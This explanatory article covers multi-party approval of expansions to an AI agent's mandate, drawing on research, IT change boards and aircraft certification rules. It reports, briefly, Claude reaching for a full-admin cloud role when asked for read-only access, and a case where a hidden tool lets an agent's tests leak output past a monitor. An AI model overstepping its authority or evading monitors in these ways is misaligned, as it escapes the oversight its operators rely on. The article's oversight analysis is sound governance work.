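# Deciding which changes to an AI system's mandate need approval from several people

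## What a mandate contains and what counts as enlarging it

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses software tools to do things such as send email, edit code, query databases or make payments. A mandate is an organisation's record of what its agent may do, for whom, with which resources and under what supervision. Mandates tend to grow as people connect new tools, raise spending limits, open the agent to other departments or drop inconvenient review steps, until the agent has more power than anyone agreed to give it.

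Multi-party approval is one safeguard against this: a change takes effect only when two or more designated people or bodies agree to it. The idea is older than AI agents, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, lists it as "dual authorization", or two-person control. NIST's control CM-5(4) requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement changes to whichever components the organisation selects, and AC-3(2) extends the requirement to selected commands. The aim is to stop one insider from doing damage alone. Two insiders can still collude, so NIST suggests rotating the duty. It also asks organisations to weigh the risk of requiring a second approval when someone must respond immediately. Both controls leave the organisation to decide which changes and commands need dual authorization,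 and for an AI system that decision is the hard part.

Requiring several people to approve every change does not work, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has some of the best data on this. Claude Code is a coding agent whose manual mode asks the user's permission for individual actions, and users approve 97% of the requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was a plainly dangerous command, planted without the testers' knowledge. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

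Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. They concern individuals approving single commands in a test environment, whereas a change of mandate would be considered by a group. But when Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so people may well look harder at a few large questions than at many small ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every action.

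The organisation needs a test, called the trigger, that sends major changes to the approvers and leaves minor ones to an ordinary decision. The trigger can miss a real expansion, so that the agent gains power nobody approved. It can also send trivial changes to the approvers, which takes up their time and leaves them less attentive to serious cases.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes existing designs that require new approval for too many changes or too few. One design ties approval to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state, so changing a single byte, even to correct a typo, cancels the approval. Another ties approval to the agent's list of tools. Under that design, correcting a typo needs no new approval, but neither does rewriting the instructions, adding a sub-agent, weakening a safety check or switching from testing code to releasing it.

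### Capability, affordance and authority

Much confusion about expansion comes from the word "can", which may refer to capability, affordance or authority. For example, a coding agent that a company uses to fix failing tests may have the skill to release software to customers. That skill is a capability (Zhang and Zhang call it competence). The agent has the affordance if it has a tool for issuing the release command. It has the authority if the release server would accept the command from this agent. Authority means the effects on the world that the surrounding organisation and software will let the system bring about.

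Each of these can change without the others. A better model raises the agent's capability but leaves its tools and permissions unchanged. An engineer who installs a release tool adds an affordance, but the agent's authority does not grow if the server still rejects its credentials. If an administrator later gives those credentials release rights, perhaps for an unrelated reason, the agent's authority expands even though nobody has changed the agent itself.

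A mandate states what authority an AI system has, and expanding the mandate gives the system more authority. Telling an agent what its job is does not set a boundary. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a language model instructed to act as a research analyst, which may still be able to construct a valid stock order and request its execution. Anthropic describes a similar real incident in which an employee asked Claude for read-only billing access and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check blocked it.

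Capability still matters to the approvers. If they accepted a wide mandate partly because the system was too weak to misuse it, they have reason to reconsider it when the system becomes more capable. They can plan for this by recording when the approval lapses.

### Writing the mandate down

Ordinary instructions make poor mandates because they leave too much unspecified. "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), doesn't say how much the agent may spend, whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the traveller's identity documents. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says that, at minimum, a mandate must be a record that the person or organisation delegating the task creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed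 89 sources and found few documented deployments that can reliably trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and let people contest it afterwards.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes modelling the record on the civil-law contract of the same name. The record identifies the person or organisation granting authority and the agent receiving it, including the agent's model and version. It also lists the tools, limits, conditions, validity period and rules for further delegation. Shajari's eleven-part structure adds permitted environments, the degree of autonomy and the agent's obligations. The table combines these into nine fields, with entries for an invented coding agent.

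| Field | Example entry | A change that widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effects | Edit files, run tests locally, propose changes for review | Merging its own changes |
| Resources and limits | One repository; 30 proposals and $100 of computing a day | A second repository; $500 a day |
| Tools | Editor, test runner and issue tracker, at named versions | A web browser |
| Data | Source code and test data; no customer records or passwords | Production logs that contain customer names |
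| Power to delegate | Up to three sub-agents, which may read but not edit | Sub-agents that edit, or that start others |
| Users and places | Twelve engineers; the development environment | All staff; the live service |
| Supervision | An engineer reviews every proposal and can stop the agent | Reviewing one proposal in ten |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027 | A later date, or none |
| Conditions that end the approval | A new model provider; any change to logging or to the review step | Deleting one of these conditions |

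The first field needs the most care, because tools can change while their names stay the same, and approvers are agreeing to the list of effects, not the tools' names. It helps to mark the effects that nobody can undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email among these, and argues for stricter controls on them than on drafting an email.

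The entries should also be simple enough for a machine to check. Racioppi restricts conditions to a small closed language (equal to this value, on this list, between these numbers, and little else), so that a reader can follow each part of a decision in one line. A condition such as "reasonable expenses" would not qualify. The software refuses anything the mandate does not mention. Without that default, the mandate would have no outer boundary, and no one could say what counts as adding to it. Each tool listed also has one of three labels: the agent may use it freely, only after a human confirms, or not at all. This makes supervision part of the mandate, so relaxing it requires a visible edit. Racioppi's system is still being built and has an evaluation plan but no results yet.

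A mandate grants standing permission, which is different from clearing a particular action. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order still needs its own compliance check. If the compliance officer withdraws clearance for that order, the order stops but the mandate doesn't change, so the people who approve changes to the mandate have nothing to decide.

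The record also needs protection from unnoticed edits. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a format in which the human approver signs a fingerprint computed from the mandate's text, so an altered mandate no longer matches its signature. The proposal has only one approver, but an organisation that requires several could have each of them sign the same fingerprint.

### When one mandate is wider than another

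With a written record, "expansion" can have an exact meaning. Let Allow(A) be the set of all actions that mandate A permits, each described in full: who asked for it, on which resource, for what amount, on what date and with what human confirmation. Mandate B is at least as wide as A if every action A permits is also permitted by B:

Allow(A) ⊆ Allow(B).

Moving from A to B is an expansion if this holds and B also permits something A does not. The definition covers supervision and expiry because each action is described in full. "Pay $500 after a human confirms" and "pay $500 without asking" are different actions, so a mandate that adds the second is wider even though the amount and the payee are the same.

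This relation is only a partial order, so in some pairs of mandates neither is wider than the other. Suppose mandate A lets an agent pay any supplier up to $1,000, and mandate B lets it pay five approved suppliers up to $5,000. Only A permits paying $800 to a supplier outside the five, and only B permits paying $3,000 to one of them. Changing from A to B widens one field and narrows another, and we can't calculate which effect is larger because dollars and suppliers have no common unit.

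A trigger should treat such a mixed change as an expansion, because the agent may then do something that nobody approved, and taking away a different power does not supply the missing approval. Zhang and Zhang's model follows this rule. It allows a pure narrowing freely but requires every other change, including one that cannot be compared with the previous mandate, to meet the conditions for an increase.

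The rule could flood the approvers, because mixed changes are common and often sensible. Splitting a mixed change into a reduction and an expansion helps. Zhang and Zhang show that any two mandates issued under the same grant have an overlap, which anyone can work out field by field by keeping the resources and kinds of effect that appear in both and taking the smaller budget. In the example, the overlap is the five approved suppliers, up to $1,000. The organisation can move to that overlap at once by an ordinary decision. The remaining change is a pure expansion, so the approvers only have to decide whether to raise the limit from $1,000 to $5,000 for those five suppliers.

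The approvers may accept the higher limit only because the supplier list gets shorter. If they approve the change, the new mandate must replace the old one as the baseline, the recorded state against which people compare later changes. Otherwise someone could restore the longer list as a "return" to something already approved, and the agent would have both the higher limit and the longer list.

Comparing mandates field by field can also mislead, because a longer list of permitted tools and actions gives an agent more power, while a longer list of conditions gives it less. Under Racioppi's rule for sub-agents, a sub-mandate is valid only if its list of permitted tools and actions is no longer than its parent's, its list of conditions is no shorter, its validity period falls within the parent's, and its supervision is no weaker.

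*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency, applies the same thinking to changes and sorts eight kinds into two levels. Raising a budget, moving the agent to a higher scope or clearing the list of permitted payees requires the owner's fingerprint or face scan. The other five, such as adding one payee or extending the expiry date, need an ordinary confirmation. Clearing the list belongs in the stricter group because the software checks the list only when it has entries, so removing them all lets the agent pay anyone. One owner gives both kinds of consent, but the same sorting can be used to decide which changes need approval from several people.

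Wang's list of eight kinds of change also has a gap. The policies restrict which blockchains and payment methods the agent may use, but none of the eight kinds covers adding a new one. The owner still has to sign the altered policy, but the change goes unclassified. A list of enlargements drawn up field by field will usually have gaps like this, so it is safer to use the list as a convenience and keep the set definition as the rule.

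Software can compare the old and new versions of a mandate if they are written as machine-readable policy. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool from Amazon's cloud business for policies written in Cedar, a language for access rules. The tool turns both policies into formulas that cover every possible request, and a solver classifies the new version as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In the paper's example, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing site into three tidier ones that look equivalent. The tool reports that they are less permissive, because the new rule against opening private files also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. This mistake was harmless in that it narrowed access, but a reader who missed it could as easily miss one that expanded access.

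Such a tool compares what policies permit, which may be less than what the agent can bring about. Zhang and Zhang describe a local test runner that is replaced by one that also sends its results to an outside server. A mandate worded only as "run tests" would be the same before and after the change. An agent can also combine permitted actions. If it may read files and use the network, it can leak the files. In general, it is impossible to compute everything an agent could bring about by chaining permitted actions, because those actions may include running arbitrary programs. The comparison therefore has to overestimate what the agent can do, which causes some false alarms.

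### The ceiling and the changes an approval may survive

The definition determines whether one mandate is wider than another, but not whether an old approval still covers an agent that has since changed, for instance by storing new rules in its memory or switching to another model. Zhang and Zhang address this question with two limits, both fixed when the approval is given.

The first is a ceiling, a set B of effects that the agent's authority may never exceed. The authority in force at a given moment, P, can be smaller. It can shrink at any time, and it can grow when the agent meets conditions set in advance, such as a record of passed tests. Whatever anyone proposes, the software grants only the part that lies within B:

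P = P(proposed) ∩ B.

No evidence from the agent's work can raise B. The agent produces much of that evidence, and a good record shows competence at a task, not resistance to a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Zhang and Zhang accept autonomy that an agent earns step by step, provided the steps end below a fixed limit. If they do not, the limit actually guaranteed is the highest step the agent could reach through its own conduct. Evidence can support a tighter security limit only if the agent cannot manufacture it, as with an outside audit or a new human signature.

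The second limit is a list of the kinds of change that the approval may survive. Zhang and Zhang call this list the transition envelope and sort the changes into six classes. A change that is not on the list suspends the approval before the agent's next protected action, even if the agent's authority has not grown. For example, switching to another model provider may leave every permitted effect unchanged, but the agent is no longer the one that people approved. Software can trim a proposal that exceeds the ceiling without human involvement, whereas a suspended approval needs a person.

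Zhang and Zhang have a single user in mind, but their argument does not depend on how many people issue the grant. Applied to multi-party approval, it makes a change major if the change would raise the ceiling or is not on the list of changes allowed without new approval. Growth beneath the ceiling can be minor, because the approvers have already agreed to everything up to it. They should therefore judge the ceiling as if the agent will use all of it. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for setting the ceiling, which remains a matter of judgement because a high ceiling weakens the guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work.

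What the ceiling buys is stated in their non-amplification theorem. However often the agent changes, every protected effect it produces lies within at least one ceiling that the user issued. A protected effect is one that a monitor, a piece of software outside the agent, is there to control. The detailed version of the theorem rests on six assumptions:

- Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor has let through.
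- The monitor's picture of the agent covers at least everything the agent could currently bring about.
- The monitor lets an action through only if it passes all the checks in the mandate.
- A sub-agent receives no more authority than its parent holds and its subtask needs, and chains of delegation are finite.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor, its store of approvals or its log.
- Each action is valid under one approval taken alone, without borrowing from a second.

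In brief, the proof is a chain of inclusions. An action's actual effects lie within the effects it requested, those effects lie within the authority in force, and that authority lies within the ceiling.

The second assumption looks the most likely to fail. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests, which it is permitted to do, and the output goes to an outside server. The monitor classes this as a permitted action and allows it every time. An organisation that wants to rely on the theorem should first check whether its enforcement software detects changes to the agent.

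The theorem also covers effects only one at a time. An agent might read a secret under one approval and send a message under another, and together these effects can disclose the secret even though each stays within bounds. The theorem doesn't establish that an action serves anyone's purpose either. Zhang and Zhang present the work as a formal model and have not measured how often approvals go stale in practice or how often a list of survivable changes would suspend an agent unnecessarily.

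### Changes that could affect authority and changes that do

Running the full comparison on every software update would be wasteful, and Shajari suggests working in stages. A change is "authorization-relevant" if it could alter what the agent may do, or the evidence and conditions on which that permission rests. It is "authority-material" only if a reassessment finds that the agent's standing authority has changed.

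Suppose a trading agent may place live orders because it did well in an evaluation, and the company then replaces its model. The evaluation tested the old model, so the change could affect the agent's authority, depending on what other evidence still applies and on the company's policy. Authority could also be affected without any change to the agent. If the evaluation was based on calm markets and the markets become volatile, the evidence is still genuine but no longer fits the situation. A fall in the account balance, however, may stop an order from going through without affecting the agent's authority. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on authority, because a large change may involve nothing that a permission depends on, while a one-line edit to a configuration file may remove the basis for several permissions.

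This suggests a two-stage trigger. The first stage is a quick, deliberately broad check of whether any part of the mandate, or of the case for approving it, depends on the thing that changed. The second stage, needed only if something does, is to work out the new authority and compare it with the baseline. Expansions and mixed changes then go to the approvers. Pure narrowings, which Shajari's second category also includes, can go ahead without their approval.

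The two approaches give different results if, for example, the company switches model providers and a fresh assessment finds that the agent should have exactly the authority it had before. Shajari would let the standing authority continue, while Zhang and Zhang would suspend the approval unless the list allowed for such a switch. Zhang and Zhang's rule fits multi-party approval better, since the approvers consented to a particular system and the team that wanted the switch may have done the fresh assessment. But the list must be drafted more carefully under their rule, because each harmless kind of change left off it leads to a needless referral.

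Shajari tested a prototype on a simulated trading desk, where it cut the agent's authority when supporting evidence stopped applying and ignored changes that nothing depended on. The test covered only one domain, and the dependencies were declared in advance. Shajari acknowledges that recognising unforeseen changes remains an open research problem. Until it is solved, a change that staff cannot trace through the declared dependencies should count as one that could affect authority and go on to the full comparison.

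## How many changes to send to the approvers: lessons from IT change boards

IT departments have faced the same sorting problem for decades, because an update to one server or firewall can interrupt a service that thousands of people use. Many of them have a change advisory board, a group of managers and technical experts that meets regularly to review proposed changes. EDUCAUSE's *IT Change Management* (2018), a guide for universities, describes three common classes of change:

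- A standard change is a routine, low-risk change that the board has approved in advance, so staff can make it without asking again.
- A normal change needs a formal request and the board's approval. Some organisations divide these into major changes, which pose significant risk or affect the whole organisation, and minor ones, which affect a small and well-defined part of it.
- An emergency change restores a failed service. A smaller emergency board may approve it, or the usual board may review it afterwards.

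Some change boards only advise. Under San José State University's *Request for Change Procedure*, a change manager authorises normal changes on the board's advice. This is weaker than multi-party approval because one person makes the decision.

Standard changes correspond to what this reference calls pre-approved changes. Under EDUCAUSE's conditions, a standard change has worked before, carries low risk, needs no extra budget and has a defined occasion for making it. It should also have written instructions, named roles, a timeline and a procedure for raising problems.

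The *Change Management System Process Guide* from Virginia Commonwealth University's Technology Services explains how a kind of change becomes pre-approved and how it can lose that status. Staff first submit it as an ordinary planned change and propose it for the pre-approved list, and the board votes. Once it is on the list, each instance still needs its own recorded request but skips the board. If an instance fails, the board and the change manager review whether that kind of change should stay on the list.

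An organisation could use the same procedure for an AI agent's mandate, but it would need to define failure differently. At VCU a change fails if, for example, it disrupts a service, overruns its scheduled time or has to be reversed. Suppose the approvers have cleared in advance any request to let a coding agent read another internal repository, and one of the repositories added this way turns out to contain customer records. The change would probably count as a success under VCU's criteria because nothing has broken, but the approvers would have good reason to take this type of request off the pre-approved list.

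VCU's method for routing other changes has a similar limit. The person requesting a change answers eleven questions, such as how many steps it involves, how long the service will be down and how hard it would be to reverse. Changes that score 30 or more points in total go to the board, while an individual approver and the change manager handle the rest. Weakening a system's security adds nine points. If the change gets the lowest score on every other question, it has 18 points plus those nine, so it totals 27 and doesn't go to the board. Giving an agent administrator rights over one department's system could score this low, because it takes a few clicks, causes no downtime and is easy to undo. The score mainly measures disruption, and expanding an agent's authority may not disrupt anything at first.

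### Evidence on whether boards work

The largest dataset comes from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The FCA also used questionnaires and industry workshops. It found that failed technology changes accounted for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harm consumers and the market.

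HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that change advisory boards (CABs) approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and that in some firms the board had not rejected a single change. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (quoted in Johnston, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, 2021). Johnston calls the boards "risk theatre", though he was writing for a company that sells an automated alternative. The FCA suggested that boards may work more like flight control than like an assurance check, which would mean that they mainly coordinate changes (Simmons & Simmons, *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, 2021).

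The number of changes may be part of the explanation. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives 2,600 incidents from major changes, a rate of 3.8%, which implies about 68,000 major changes. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports an average of 35,000 changes of all kinds per firm, so the sample must have included roughly 30 firms. An average firm would then have made more than 40 major changes a week. A board that saw all of them in a two-hour weekly meeting would have had less than three minutes for each.

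Still, the approval rate alone does not show that the boards were useless. Suppose they had approved everything without reading it. The 3.8% incident rate would then be the share of bad proposals, and a board with perfect foresight would have approved the other 96.2%. Both a perfect board and a worthless one could therefore approve more than 90% of changes. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the rejected changes would have turned out, but nobody made them.

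Boards also have a good defence, because bad proposals may never reach the vote. Reed College's *Change Advisory Board (CAB) Standard* requires a technical peer to confirm that a change is sound and has a workable reversal plan before the board considers it. At VCU, a rejected request closes permanently and the requester has to start again, but the board can instead send a request back for more information. Members who only want a better plan will naturally do that, and the improved version later counts as an approval. People may also prepare their requests more carefully because they know a board will read them.

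This defence is plausible, but the FCA's figures cannot confirm it. An organisation could check its own board by recording how many requests people withdraw or change substantially before approval. If those numbers are also close to zero, the board is probably not stopping much.

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their organisation required formal approval of significant changes from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change board. The researchers looked for evidence that formal approval was linked to a lower rate of failed changes and found none. They did find support for the idea that approvals could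 do harm by slowing releases down, which makes each release larger and more likely to cause trouble.

This finding calls for caution because the survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether boards make organisations perform badly or badly performing organisations set up boards. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after problems with releases, which would produce the same correlation even if the approvals did no harm. Two of the four measures that define a low performer are about speed, and boards slow changes by design. The researchers also recruited through email lists, social media and respondents' own contacts, and acknowledge that the sample is probably limited to people familiar with DevOps, a movement that favours fast, automated releases. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) associates effective change management with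 much less manual approval, but it is also an industry survey and doesn't establish causation.

The finding on failed changes is harder to dismiss, because organisations set up boards to prevent failures. If boards prevented many, the data should probably show some sign of it. However, an organisation that created a board because its systems were fragile could still have more failures than its peers, even if the board reduced them.

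DORA's researchers recommend that a colleague on the same team review each change and that automatic limits apply even if the colleague approves it, such as a block on any change that raises computing costs above a threshold. DORA's current guidance warns against using the same approval process for all changes, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the ones that need attention. It still gives boards a role in important business decisions, such as how much risk to accept to release a product sooner. Giving an AI agent more authority is closer to this kind of decision than to a routine software update.

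The FCA and DORA both studied ordinary failures, mostly outages and degraded service, which are frequent enough to count. Severe harm from an over-powerful agent might follow from one expansion in 10,000. An organisation that approves 50 expansions a year would then expect one such case in 200 years, so it could learn almost nothing from its own record about whether its approvers were preventing such cases. An expansion that gives an agent more power than it needs can also look like a success for a long time, because the agent works well. The studies are good evidence that approval processes can become slow and habitual, but they provide little evidence on whether a small group can recognise a rare and serious mistake when it has time to look.

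### How review time thins out

Approvers have limited time, so the more changes they receive, the less time they can spend on each. If k approvers have H hours a year between them, and each of them reads all n changes, the time each approver can give to one change is

t = H / (k × n).

If three approvers have 100 hours each, they can each spend 20 minutes on every change when there are 300 changes, or two hours when there are 50.

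To see how this affects the number of mistakes the approvers catch, suppose an organisation makes 300 changes a year, six of them dangerous. It can send all 300 to the approvers or use a trigger to select some. The figures in the table are invented, and assume that longer reviews catch more, with diminishing returns, and that a narrower trigger misses more of the dangerous changes.

| Changes sent | Time per approver on each | Dangerous changes among them | Chance that the group catches each | Expected number caught |
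|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 minutes | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2 hours | 5 | 85% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10 hours | 2 | 99% | 2.0 |

Approvers catch more than twice as many dangerous changes when they receive 50 changes instead of all 300, even though one dangerous change never reaches them. Sending them only ten loses most of that benefit, because they study those few exhaustively while four dangerous changes go through as minor ones.

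The result holds even if the sorting is quite poor. If only three of the six dangerous changes were among the 50, the approvers would still expect to catch about 2.6 of them. The result depends much more on how much extra time helps. If 20 minutes were enough to catch 75% of dangerous changes, sending all 300 would catch 4.5 and be slightly better than sending 50. An organisation can roughly estimate how much extra time helps by asking its approvers to review old proposals with known flaws, first quickly and then at length.

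The table also treats all dangerous changes as equally bad. If the one the trigger misses is the worst of the six, sending 50 may be the wrong choice despite the higher count. A ceiling on the agent's authority limits the damage from a change someone wrongly classed as minor.

### When a change is worth escalating

Whether a particular change should go to the approvers depends on how much harm their review would prevent and what the review would cost. Let p be the probability that the change causes harm if nobody reviews it, L the size of the loss, and q the probability that a review would prevent that harm, either by stopping the change or by improving it. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it falls to (1 − q)pL, but the organisation also pays C for the approvers' time and D for the delay. The review is worthwhile if

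(1 − q)pL + C + D < pL,

which simplifies to

qpL > C + D.

In words, the expected harm avoided must exceed the cost of review and delay.

Suppose three approvers spend two hours each at $150 an hour, and waiting a week for their decision costs $1,500. The review then costs $2,400. If it has an 85% chance of preventing the harm, it is worth having whenever the expected loss is above about $2,800. A change with a one-in-ten chance of causing a $2,000 outage has an expected loss of $200, so it should not go to the approvers. A change with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 million loss should go to them, because its expected loss is $5,000. A trigger based only on how likely a change is to go wrong would send them the first change and not the second.

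A hurried review of the second change would cost more than it would save. If each approver spent only 20 minutes on it, their time would cost $150 and the delay would still cost $1,500, for a total of $1,650. With a 30% chance of preventing the harm, the review would avoid an expected loss of $1,500.

Once the approvers have no spare time, every extra change takes time from the others, so C should include the mistakes they will then miss in those other changes. D should include the value of good changes that they wrongly refuse. Both are easy to leave out.

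The value of q deserves as much attention as the size of the possible loss. If the approvers can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, sending it to them achieves nothing, however serious the danger. DORA's guidance similarly warns that board members may be too far removed from a technical change to understand its implications. Approvers are more likely to help when they are deciding what the agent should be allowed to do and a technical reviewer has already checked that the change is described accurately.

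An organisation will rarely know p, especially for a kind of harm it has never experienced. It can still use the formula to check a proposed trigger against a few examples. The formula also gives a reason to speed up reviews, since a lower D makes it worthwhile to send more changes.

### What people do when an agent keeps asking

The calculations above assume that approvers use the time they have, but experience with coding agents suggests that people stop doing so when they receive too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier, and an older Anthropic figure of 93%, could mean only that most requests are harmless. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people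 review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". These are self-reports, and people are probably less careful than they say. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

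Users also respond to frequent requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules covered any command run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Some of these users were probably working in an isolated environment where the risk was small, but others may have been tired of approving requests. A person who writes such a rule expands the agent's mandate without anyone else's approval, so a system that asks about too many small things can lead to large expansions that only one person has reviewed.

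For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The same caution applies to pre-approving changes. If approvers have accepted a kind of change 50 times in a row, it may be safe, or they may have stopped reading the requests. Approvers should carefully examine that kind of change once before pre-approving it.

People approving a change of mandate are less likely to tire than people approving single commands, but their mistakes do more harm. A user may see dozens of commands in an afternoon and wants to finish the task. A group that considers one change of mandate a week has time to read it, and some of its members may have no stake in the agent's current task. But the user can see the exact command, while the group is permitting possibly thousands of actions that the agent hasn't yet chosen. Suppose a new permission carries a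 one-in-100,000 risk of serious harm each time the agent uses it, and the agent uses it 200 times a day for 250 days. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious incident in the year is about 39%. Approvers should therefore judge the permission by its expected use over its whole life.

People may not do better with general rules. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer and some wrote rules in advance. The rules people wrote blocked less overreach than either alternative. One likely reason is that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decision until the agent was about to act. A human had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

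Yan's participants were individuals setting rules for a simulation, and a group with technical advice might write better rules. But approvers of a mandate can make the same choice by listing most actions as allowed "after a human confirms". That would leave the hard decisions to a single user, who would face them one at a time in the middle of other work.

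## Writing the test for a major change: aircraft certification and other regulated fields

An organisation has to write its trigger in words that staff can apply to changes nobody has thought of yet. Regulators have written such tests for aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and, more recently, AI systems. They mostly use five wordings, often in combination:

- **Default to major:** every change is major unless it fits a narrow definition of minor.
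- **List of examples:** staff compare the change with cases that someone has already classified.
- **Screening questions:** one "yes" makes the change major.
- **Numerical limit:** the change is major above a certain size.
- **Failed assumption:** the change is major if something the approvers relied on has stopped being true.

### Aircraft: major unless the effect is negligible

In the United States, an aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Section 21.93 of the aviation regulations sets the test for whether a change to a certified design is minor or major. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the wording as of August 2026. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects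 airworthiness. All other changes are major. For a major change, the manufacturer must give the FAA supporting data, show that the altered design meets the rules and sign a statement that it does. For a minor change, the manufacturer can use a method acceptable to the FAA and submit the data afterwards.

Section 21.93 defines minor changes and treats all others as major. This matters because people who write rules will always forget something. Under this rule, a forgotten kind of change goes to review, and if the review turns out to be pointless, somebody will complain and the regulator can correct the rule. If the rule defined major changes instead, a forgotten kind would skip review and probably nobody would notice.

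The word "appreciable" is the weak point, since a manufacturer in a hurry can argue that almost any effect is too slight to count. The test for an AI mandate doesn't need such a word, because the set comparison described earlier shows whether a change expands the mandate at all. The approvers can allow harmless expansions by listing them in advance.

Section 21.93 has a separate test for noise. For most kinds of aircraft, any voluntary change that "may increase" noise is an "acoustical change", even if it is minor in every other respect. An organisation could add a similar test for a harm that its general trigger might miss, such as exposing personal data.

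### Grades of major change

The regulations divide major changes further, and the grade determines how much the manufacturer must prove again.

| Grade | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | The change meets none of the criteria for significance | The manufacturer may usually keep to the older rules that applied to the existing design |
| Significant | The change alters the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions used for certification | The changed and affected areas must usually meet today's rules |
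| Substantial | The change is so extensive that the manufacturer must show compliance again almost from scratch | The manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate |

A change that meets any one of the three criteria is automatically significant, even if the manufacturer argues that the new version is safer. The regulation lists configuration and construction as one item, but the FAA's guidance on these rules, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), treats them separately. General configuration covers features that distinguish one model from another. Construction covers materials and methods, so replacing a metal airframe with a composite one would count.

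Two details of the guidance would carry over well to AI systems. A manufacturer that volunteers to meet the latest rules doesn't have to argue about whether its change is significant. Similarly, a team willing to seek approval shouldn't have to prove that approval is required. The guidance also warns that whether a change is significant doesn't depend on whether the model gets a new name.

The FAA publishes tables of changes it has already classified. A manufacturer can look up its own change or, if it isn't there, find one of similar type and size and use it alongside the three criteria. This works well only when the change resembles a listed example. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) comes from a committee set up after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, when Congress ordered a review of these rules. It quotes an international group of aviation authorities,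 which found some of the examples "neither fully adequate nor complete". The committee adds that some examples of substantial change are unrealistic, such as turning a subsonic aircraft into a supersonic one. Examples this obvious don't help anyone classify a change, so a list for an AI mandate should instead consist of close pairs, such as two new data sources where only one needs approval, and explain the difference.

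Manufacturers must also group related changes before classifying them. Changes are related if they depend on each other or if one cannot exist without another. To carry more passengers, a manufacturer might lengthen the fuselage, which adds weight and may in turn require more thrust. The FAA judges these changes together. If the manufacturer modernises the cockpit electronics at the same time, that change gets its own classification because it has a separate purpose. Similarly, suppose a company wants its customer support agent to issue refunds, which requires a payment tool, permission to edit accounts and a spending limit. Each request could look modest if it went to a different administrator.

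Grouping changes can also hide an expansion. When the US nuclear regulator revised its rule on changes in 1999, several commenters wanted to evaluate all the changes in a single project together. That is reasonable when one change makes sense only with the others, but it could also let a project's safety improvements offset a new danger, making the total look harmless. For an AI mandate, staff should add up everything that a group of changes permits and ignore what it takes away, as with any other mixed change.

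### When the assumptions behind an approval fail

The criterion about assumptions is the most useful for AI, because an agent's circumstances can change while its software and permissions stay the same. The FAA's 2016 guidance defines the assumptions as the evaluations and decisions that led to approval of the original product's characteristics, including its role, operating limits and any required pilot training. The assumptions fail if, for instance, a manufacturer converts a land-based aeroplane to operate from water.

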